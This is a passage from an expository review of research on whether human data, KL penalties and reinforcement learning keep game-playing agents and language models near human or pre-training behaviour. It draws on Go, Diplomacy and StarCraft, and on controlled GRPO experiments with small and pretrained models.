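Even the least constrained search in this experiment matched human moves at a rate within about one percentage point of the imitation network's, while winning around 95% of games against that network. Jacob and colleagues also tested three versions of the self-taught program KataGo, which matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of human Go moves, compared with 57.8% for the human-trained network. However, the human-trained programs' win rate was measured against their own network without search, which is weaker than the players it imitates, so the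 experiment does not show that a program could become superhuman while staying this close to human play. The experiment also used only short searches and did not retrain the networks on the results.

### Games in which players need shared conventions

In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, a program often gains by playing moves that other players expect. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player needs 18 to win. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order names the exact move that player makes. In the "no-press" version that these researchers use, players may not talk, so allies must infer each other's intentions from their moves. If nobody wins, a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players'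 squares. Seven equally good players therefore average 1/7, or 14.3%.

As a simple model, suppose two allies each choose one of two provinces to attack. Both score 1 if they choose the same province and 0 if they don't. Always attacking the same province together is a Nash equilibrium, whichever province it is, because neither ally can gain by changing alone. Self-play will settle on one of these two equilibria, and nothing in the rules favours the one people use. With ten independent choices of this kind, a self-taught player has one chance in 1,024 of matching all the human conventions.

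More training can't improve those odds, because both conventions work equally well for a player paired with its own copy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that self-play does not guarantee good results with people in cooperative games, even with infinite computing power and memory. It gives the example of a program that learns to communicate by talking to its own copies, which would almost certainly not end up using English.

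Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, don't have this problem. Suppose self-play reaches an equilibrium in which the program uses strategy x, its opponent uses y, and the program's average result is v. The opponent can't gain by switching from y, and its gains are the program's losses, so no other reply can push the program's average result below v. Strategy x therefore guarantees an average of at least v against anyone, including people with completely different habits. In a balanced game, this means the program doesn't lose on average. AlphaZero's training runs arrived at different best replies in the Ruy Lopez, but if the replies are equally good, a program can safely use either one, because its opponent doesn't need to expect that choice.

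The need to cooperate matters more than the number of players. Self-play has also produced very strong programs for six-player poker, where players mostly compete.

### A Diplomacy agent trained from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested DORA, an agent that learned without human data. They first used a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck, even though the players could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. Its strategy only approximated an equilibrium, so the guarantee above did not fully protect it. A program trained to exploit DORA's weaknesses beat it 90.5% of the time.

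Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA on the seven-player game and placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an older agent whose search uses networks trained on human games. Their own HumanDNVI-NPU started from human games and then trained by self-play.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
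| DORA | A second DORA, from a different random seed | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |

DORA did worse than average among human-like agents, while a human-like agent did far worse among DORAs. The two DORA runs also scored poorly when they played with each other, apparently because they had learned different conventions. Both used the same algorithm and no human data, so neither a lack of skill nor a clash between people and machines explains their poor scores.

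The agent that started from human games did much better than DORA among human-like opponents. Its best version used the original human-trained policy to suggest actions throughout the training games and stopped training early. Both choices limited how far it could move from human play. Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted 37.8% of the orders people gave to their units, while DORA predicted 29.1%.

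Some researchers have tried to train agents without human data to cooperate with people, and have had some success in simplified games. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, as of 2022 these methods had not produced agents that could compete with people in large cooperative games.

### Anchoring the search to human play

Jacob and colleagues designed a search for Diplomacy, called piKL-hedge, that keeps to human habits by subtracting a KL penalty from the expected score. Each player looks for the policy π that maximises

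u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

where u(π) is the expected score given what the other players do, τ is an anchor policy trained on human games, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent cannot solve this once and for all, because the other players' choices depend on its own. It approaches the solution in rounds:

1. For each player, it gives every candidate action a a probability roughly proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average score that the action would have earned in the rounds so far.
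2. It draws one action for each player from these probabilities.
3. It updates every Q(a) according to what the others have just done.

After 512 rounds, the agent plays its average policy over all of them. The formula in step 1 has the same form as the best policy for a language model under a KL penalty. An action that people choose a hundredth as often as their favourite needs an advantage of λ · ln 100 to become equally likely. This is 0.46 at λ = 0.1, nearly half the score for winning the game outright, but less than half a percent of that score at λ = 0.001.

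Jacob and colleagues proved that the average policy's KL divergence from the anchor eventually stays below the highest possible score divided by λ. Diplomacy scores go up to 1, so this limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. These limits are so loose that only experiments can show how human-like the agents are.

The researchers placed one agent with this search among six copies of the imitation policy. A seventh copy in that agent's place would average 14.3%.

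| Penalty λ | Score among six imitation agents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| None | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and was clearly stronger. In the chess and Go experiments, weakening the prior always made the program win more, but here the best score came with a mild penalty. At λ = 0.001, the agent also predicted people better than search without a penalty. A player who needs others to cooperate benefits from predicting their actions more accurately.

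This test especially favors anchored agents, because the six opponents were copies of the anchor. In games with a mixed pool of agents, the lead over a search without a penalty was smaller, at 32.9% to 31.3%. Even the search without a penalty took all its candidate actions, up to 30 per player, from the human-trained policy and its value estimates from human games.

### Anchoring the training as well

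In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built the anchored search into self-play training. Training penalized every player for departing from the same human-trained policy, which stayed fixed throughout, but the penalty's weight, λ, varied between players. For the agent Diplodocus-Low, each simulated player's λ was either 0.0001 or 0.1, and for Diplodocus-High it was either 0.01 or 0.1. The agents therefore learned to play among some players who kept close to human habits and others who were freer to pursue a high score.

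In a real game, the agents modelled the other players with a range of penalties (λ) up to 0.1. For their own actions, they used a λ of 0.01 on the first turn, to make their openings more varied and more like people's, and only 0.0001 after that. The pressure to be human-like therefore applied mostly to the agents' predictions of other players.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared the new agents with earlier ones, retrained with the same network design. The agents can be roughly ranked by the amount of human influence on their training.

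| Agent | Human data in self-play training | Score in a mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and the human-trained policy suggests actions during training | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Permanent penalty for leaving the human-trained policy | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 29% |

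Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. Starting training from human data made little difference on its own, but human influence that lasted through training made a large difference. The comparison does not isolate the effect of human data in training, because Diplodocus also used its anchored search when it played these games. Diplodocus also had an advantage in this population, because all eight of the fixed agents relied on human-trained networks and five of them used the same kind of anchored search.

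In a second comparison, the agents were tracked through training and all used the same search at test time. DNVI began as an imitation of people, but its policy predicted human moves worse as self-play continued. DORA's policy also moved away from human play. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate. In this game, at least, reinforcement learning weakened the human-like behaviour that a program had learned at the start, and a permanent penalty largely prevented this.

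The researchers also organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
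| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games. BRBot trained to score as highly as possible against the imitation policy, with no penalty on its own play. The standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people, but DORA's score was clearly lower. The organisers' contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

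Three expert players judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and one as the most human-like, though they disagreed about which. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak. The third found it very human-like, but noticed moves that were stronger than a person's and that a person would not be expected to make. An anchored agent can therefore seem human in how it forms alliances and still find tactics that people miss.

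The experts' remarks suggest that conventions were only part of DORA's problem. One observed that it did not seem to account for vindictiveness and repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack. Another saw easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. Those blunders may have a related cause, since games with people lead to positions that DORA rarely met in self-play, and its value estimates for those positions were probably poor.

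### Human examples as a guide to exploration

Human data can also help in two-player games, where conventions don't matter, if good strategies are hard to find by trial and error. StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to predict players' actions in recorded human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the network sometimes received a summary of the strategy the human player had followed, which let it learn many different human strategies instead of an average of them. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to train it to win against a mixture of opponents.

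AlphaStar was trained with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy it had learned from human games. According to Jacob and colleagues, the penalty was meant to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies, not to make the program play like a person. DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server. A program can therefore start from human data, keep such a penalty during later training, and still play very well. The ranking alone is not enough to determine how much the human data used at the start, the strategy summaries or the penalty contributed.

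Designers can help a program explore without human examples, but they usually have to supply other knowledge instead. For the team video game Dota 2, experts designed intermediate rewards that guided a self-taught program towards winning. DORA had to explore Diplomacy, where a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position where France is doing well, except that exactly two of Austria's possible actions would drive out a key French unit. A program choosing Austria's actions at random would find one of the two about once in a million attempts.

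To explore, DORA starts with an action it already rates highly, picks a place on the map, and changes the orders of the player's units next to it. In the two-player game, an agent trained without any such exploration reached an Elo rating of 927. Adding completely random actions raised this to 956, and adding the local changes raised it to 1,023. The local changes contain no examples of human play, but they rely on the designers' insight that neighbouring units often need to act together.

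## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

When a language model solves a problem in an unusual way after reinforcement learning (RL), researchers usually can't tell whether the method came from RL or from the text the model was trained on earlier. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point out that nobody knows exactly what text large models were trained on, so nobody can be sure which reasoning skills a base model already has. Some researchers therefore generate millions of examples with a program and train a small model from scratch on only those. They then know whether a strategy was absent, rare or common in the data before RL began, and they can change how common it was and repeat the experiment.

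These comparisons are cleaner than those in Go and Diplomacy, but the demonstrations come from a program instead of humans. They therefore directly test only whether RL keeps a model close to whatever it first imitated.

### Group-based reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of RL for language models whose answers a program can check. It repeats four steps:

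1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. These attempts form a group.
2. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. In a group of four with one success, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

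Many versions also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and subtract a KL penalty.

If the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The model also gets no reinforcement for a strategy it never tries, much as a tree search gains no information about a move it never visits.

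### A key that stops working

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text game in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit of a room. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. After a failure the player sees only the word "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed lock.

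If a share ν of locks has changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures with the key is, by Bayes' rule,

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k)

With ν = 5%, π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try remains, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 · (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

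The training data consisted of 9 million games by a scripted player that had access to these probabilities but did not use them optimally. After k failures, it switched to the hammer with probability π(k). For example, it switched 57% of the time after two failures, when it should always have switched. Small language models with 10.7 million parameters learned to imitate this player. The researchers then trained them using GRPO without a KL penalty.

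| Share of changed locks | Failures so far | Scripted player switches | Base model switches | After RL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

After RL, the models used the key more often than the scripted player did when it was the better choice, and less often when the other tool was better. This happened even though the key had worked in most of the rewarded games, which might have been expected to strengthen the habit of using it. On new problems, RL closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. RL could therefore easily change a habit learned by imitation, as long as the data also showed the alternative often enough.

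### When the data rarely show the better move

Sanchez-Corcuera's team then made the switch rarer by mixing in games from another scripted player that tried the key four times before switching, too late to win under the step limits used in RL. They created seven levels of rarity, with the switch to the hammer after two failures making up from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 decisions in the data. At each level, they trained ten base models and ran RL on each model with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts.

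Nine of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch at 1 in 23, but none of 90 runs did at 1 in 232 or fewer. RL even cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

These models were trained without a KL penalty, and they stayed near their training data because they almost never tried the alternative. In a later test, the researchers added a penalty with a weight of 1, far above the 0.04 they give as an example of common practice. Runs then needed about 50% more successes to learn the alternative. Removing a penalty can thus make a new strategy easier to learn, but it doesn't make the model try one.

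Near the boundary, the model usually learned either all the rules or none. The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. The researchers counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. Of the 210 runs, the model learned no rules in 138, all nine in 53, and some in 19. The same base model could succeed with one group size and fail with another, so a single RL run near this boundary is weak evidence of what RL can do.

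### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a number, calculable before RL starts, that predicts which runs will learn the switch. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. If a single attempt at a problem does this with probability q, the group size is N and the run presents the problem r times, the expected number is

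D = Σ r · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

with the sum running over all the problems in the run. A curve fitted to 400 runs gives a run about a one in ten chance of learning the switch when D is 10, an even chance at 35, and nine in ten at 80.

This explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. The hammer only wins when the lock has changed, which happens in 5% of these problems. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 covers 400 problems. About 20 of those have a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups can be successful. In groups of 4, the same number of attempts covers 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed lock. Suppose each attempt at a changed lock has a 1% chance of finding the hammer in time. Groups of 4 then give about 50 successful groups, and groups of 256 give about 18. At those counts, the fitted curve predicts success in 69% of runs with groups of 4 and 23% of runs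 with groups of 256. In the experiment, with the switch at its most frequent level, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned it, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256. More successes within one group add little, because the first success already makes the group favour the hammer.

The count also explains the 90 failures. The researchers returned to the level where the switch made up 1 in 232 decisions and gave RL four or eight times its original budget. With these larger budgets, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, close to the predicted 15.1. They estimate that RL would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer. More RL can therefore move a model away from the strategies common in its training data, but the amount needed rises roughly in proportion to how rare the better strategy is in that data.

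How a training budget is used also matters. Showing the model the same 400 problems eight times each, instead of once, raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to 10 of 10. Repetition helped more than the formula predicts because the model's chance of success on a problem grew with practice. Restarting from the base model reduced success. With one, two, four and eight restarts sharing one budget, 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 base models, respectively, learned the switch at least once. A run that seems to have learned nothing may have made progress that a restart discards.

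### Using the hammer where nobody had tried it

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. RL can't have reinforced that particular action, so the model seems to have learned more generally to try the other tool when the usual one fails.

All the game's rules, including 30 that the researchers did not test, follow this pattern, and the base model learned to switch by training on all of them together. Success with any rule would then strengthen the same mechanism in the network. Sanchez-Corcuera's team offers this as a likely explanation but has not looked inside the networks to check it.

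If planners trained on human data generalise in the same way, they may apply a habit learned from people in situations where no person has ever applied it. A model of human behaviour would assign such an action a very low probability, although an expert might immediately recognise the idea behind it.

### Shortcuts built from practised steps

The hammer did appear in the data, though rarely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether RL could produce strategies that the data never contained. Their puzzles use an alphabet of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three longer strings. For example, a expands into qs, q into nd, and s into iq. A contraction reverses an expansion. They trained the base model on random chains of single expansions and contractions, none of which was meant to solve a puzzle.

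In RL, the model received a word and a target letter, and had to write a chain of rewrites from one to the other. To get from ndiq to a in single steps, it could write

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The answer could be at most 256 tokens long. A solution written one step at a time fit within this limit at the easiest level but not at harder ones, so the model had to shorten its solutions. It could make two independent contractions at once, as in ndiq → qs, or skip an intermediate word, as in qiq → a. Both shortcuts follow from the rules, but neither appeared in the training data.

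On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts. Early in training, RL mainly made the single contractions more reliable. The model then combined contractions into shortcuts and eventually settled on a set of shortcuts that it kept reusing. Because RL needs successes to reinforce, the model presumably found its first shortcuts on easier problems, and each shortcut then made success on harder problems more likely.

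Abdulsalam's team compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which also samples several attempts but keeps only the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. The model trained this way improved quickly and then stalled, producing many invalid shortcuts. The reward checked that the chain of words was unbroken and ended at the target, but not that every rewrite obeyed the grammar, so an attempt could count as successful despite an invalid step.

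The difference comes from the failures. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes the step more likely if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning never uses the failures, so it copies the step along with the rest of the successful attempt. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction, which fits the good early results of rejection fine-tuning.

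The arrangement of the base model's training data also mattered. When contractions were less common in the random chains, the models never reliably developed shortcuts. Such chains also have fewer contractions in a row, so the researchers trained other models on data with as many contractions as an intermediate setting, but more scattered. These models did about as badly as those trained on few contractions. RL apparently needed sequences of steps it could compress, and practice with the individual steps was not enough.

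### The same test on a pretrained model

The shortcuts in the letter puzzles are fixed strings, so a model could memorise them. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model by example to remove one operation at a time.

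At the four harder levels, where such a solution was too long, this model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level with 16 attempts per problem, always using at least one valid shortcut. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't have memorised the shortcuts as strings.

| Shortcut | Needed during RL? | Correct uses on new circuits |
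|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

"Y xor Y" is always false and "Y xor not Y" is always true, so the first three shortcuts all remove a part whose value never changes. The model also removed such a part in a case where training had not required it. It never used the last shortcut, which works for a different reason.

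This test is less controlled than the letter puzzles, because Qwen3-4B had read human text that almost certainly included logic. However, the last shortcut is a standard textbook law called absorption. If RL had mainly brought back textbook knowledge from pretraining, we might expect the model to use this law at least occasionally. But the model may have failed to connect the law with the meaningless tokens.

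### Choosing a strategy and improving it

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found much less novelty. The researchers used a smaller Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10 and have arbitrary labels. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. The researchers taught the model to reason forwards through the operations, backwards from the result, or both ways, using examples of two to five steps. The table shows its accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

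| Methods in the examples | Problem type | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both, chosen at random | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
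| Both, chosen at random | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

The model that had seen both methods quickly learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy's team calls this strategy selection, and it accounted for most of the gain. Getting better at a method the model already knew, which the team calls strategy improvement, was slower and required RL problems harder than the examples. A model that had seen only forward reasoning stayed at about 11% on inversion problems, hardly better than guessing among 11 possible answers.

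These runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Doubling the weight changed the final rewards by at most two percentage points at the standard learning rate and group size. As in the key-and-hammer game, the contents of the examples mattered much more than the penalty.

Krishnamurthy's team attributes two other reported effects of RL to these mechanisms. The first is amplification, where a way of reasoning becomes much more common after RL. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's answers used forward reasoning, because that method suited those problems. A growing habit in a large model may therefore reflect the mix of problems rather than a general tendency of RL to reinforce that habit. The second effect is combining skills into longer solutions, which the team treats as a form of improvement.

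### Do models need examples of combining skills?

One experiment tested skill combination by chaining arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. When the examples included chains of two, RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five. When they included only separate problems, RL on the longer chains did not improve the model's performance on them, even though it could solve each part.

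Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a different result. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering characters. The functions had meaningless names like "func_16" so that the names wouldn't reveal what they did. They then used RL to train the model on problems that applied one function to the output of another, with no worked examples of such combinations. They tested it on combinations of functions left out of RL. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions gave almost no improvement on such problems, and rejection fine-tuning on the two-function problems never exceeded 2.6% on problems with three functions.

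Yuan and colleagues also gave the models 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with five functions, the RL-trained model's lead over the earlier model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If RL had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk. They suggest that the lead shrank in some studies of large models because those models could already solve most of the test problems.

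The ability to combine functions also carried over to a task in which the model had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given integers. With three integers, accuracy rose from about 17% to 35%, although RL had used only string problems. A model that had not first learned the basic skills of the number task failed completely.

Other work supports the view that RL must train models directly on combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed when a problem required both. Yuan's team attributes this failure to RL problems that never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks much less reliably.

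This doesn't explain the failure in the arithmetic experiment, where RL did reward combinations. Abdulsalam's team suspects that Llama had learned ways of combining operations in pretraining. But the Qwen model in the arithmetic experiment was also pretrained on a great deal of text, so this can be only part of the answer. Another possibility is that the RL problems were too hard. Yuan's team trained on combinations of two functions, and their model already solved about 5% of problems with three. Krishnamurthy's team trained first on examples with no chains, then on chains of three to five parts.

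The number of successful groups could test this explanation if we counted only groups in which an attempt succeeded by actually solving the chain. With 11 possible answers, a model that guesses will have at least one correct answer in about 53% of groups of eight, and it learns nothing about combining steps from these lucky guesses.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Abdulsalam's team calls a shortcut new if it is a valid procedure that the base model did not produce in practice. Krishnamurthy's team would probably call some of the same changes improvement. All three studies found that RL built on skills the model already had, and none shows RL creating the basic steps.

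### How much exposure is enough

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a setting a base model needs to have seen before RL can carry a skill over to it. They trained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems that could place the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting appeared in problems of up to 20 operations, and the other only in problems of two. They then used RL to train the models on both settings at all lengths. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the base model's training data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

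In the neglected setting, the models' correct solutions to problems of up to ten operations mostly reproduced patterns from the familiar setting. On longer problems, the models produced more new patterns, especially if their training data before RL had included more of the neglected setting.

The difficulty of the RL problems mattered too. In a separate experiment, the base models learned from problems of 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base models could sometimes solve, extended their range to problems of 15 to 20. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised accuracy on the first attempt but did not increase the share solved within 128 attempts.

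Rewarding partial progress can reduce the need for complete successes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on one competition problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Training raised this to 10.2% with a reward only for the right answer, and to 92.2% with partial credit for five key steps. But when the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it never solved the problem under either reward. The count of successful groups applies to rewards for complete success, so it would not have captured the effect of partial credit. The five steps came from a known solution, so partial credit can also bring in human knowledge. However, some of the model's answers combined steps in ways that differed from the solution used in its earlier training.

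Worked examples can also provide the first successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to apply four string functions in a row. Direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy. Training first on examples of combined functions reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%, with half the training budget of direct RL.

### Limits for models trained on human text

A real corpus contains many versions of the same idea, so a strategy that is missing in one form may be present in another. To count successful groups, researchers must be able to recognise the new strategy and estimate how often the base model succeeds with it. In the key-and-hammer game, they knew in advance that they were looking for the hammer, but nobody knows what a successful method for an unsolved mathematical problem looks like.

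The threshold of 35 groups is also specific to one game and one training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera's team changed the recipe in 12 ways, including varying the model size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did, but the threshold moved. For instance, a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold. Their formula could not predict the threshold for learning rates or model sizes outside the range used to fit it.

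Models trained on ordinary text show hints of similar behaviour. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a model with a billion parameters at several points during its pretraining. RL applied after 4 billion tokens raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. But for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL worked with some random seeds and failed with others. This resembles the runs near the boundary in the key-and-hammer game, though it could have other causes.

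Sanchez-Corcuera's team tried its game on OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. After a single failure, the fully trained version switched tools 95% of the time when the usual pairing of tool and obstacle was weak, but only 74% of the time when it was strong. Familiar pairings therefore made it more reluctant to switch. But it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so the researchers could not run RL on it or count its successful groups.

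## Language models measured before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can test a large language model before and after reinforcement learning (RL) and compare which problems it solves, although they cannot remove a strategy from the text it was already trained on. Most of these comparisons concern RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, as in the GRPO experiments on small models. Researchers have disagreed about the results since 2025. Some conclude that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Others find problems that a model solves after RL and apparently could not solve before.

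### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from Yue and colleagues. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics. The models answered six sets of mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with more attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with pictures, although the models in those tests had already had some instruction training before RL.

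The two versions also tended to solve the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue's team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model itself, without a KL penalty, and tested it at several points during training:

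| Share of problems solved | Before RL | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, first attempt | 9.9% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, within 256 attempts | 67.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| New problems, first attempt | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| New problems, within 256 attempts | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 steps produced 82% of the gain in first-attempt accuracy but only 15% of the loss in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. On a third, easier set, the model at 150 steps solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did (97.2% against 96.2%). So the loss came mostly from further training, after the model had already made most of its first-attempt gain.

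Another test in the same study used perplexity to measure how predictable the RL-trained model's answers were to the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers, which suggests that the base model could easily have produced them. The test covered only two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model.

By contrast, a model of the same family trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This result rules out network size as the source of the base model's limits. The limits seem to arise because RL takes its examples from the model's own attempts.

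### Problems gained and lost

Language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Invisible Leash?* whether a model produced a correct solution within a fixed number of attempts. They used thousands of attempts per question for most comparisons and sorted the questions by which model had solved them.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
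|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. Suppose a model solves a question once in n attempts on average, both before and after RL. If each version gets n attempts, there is a 47% chance that exactly one version solves it. But chance produces gains and losses in roughly equal numbers, so it can't plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses, though it could explain 16 against 23.

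Most of these comparisons did not start from base models in the strict sense. ProRL and Nemotron, for instance, began with models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the text they stayed close to was largely machine-generated.

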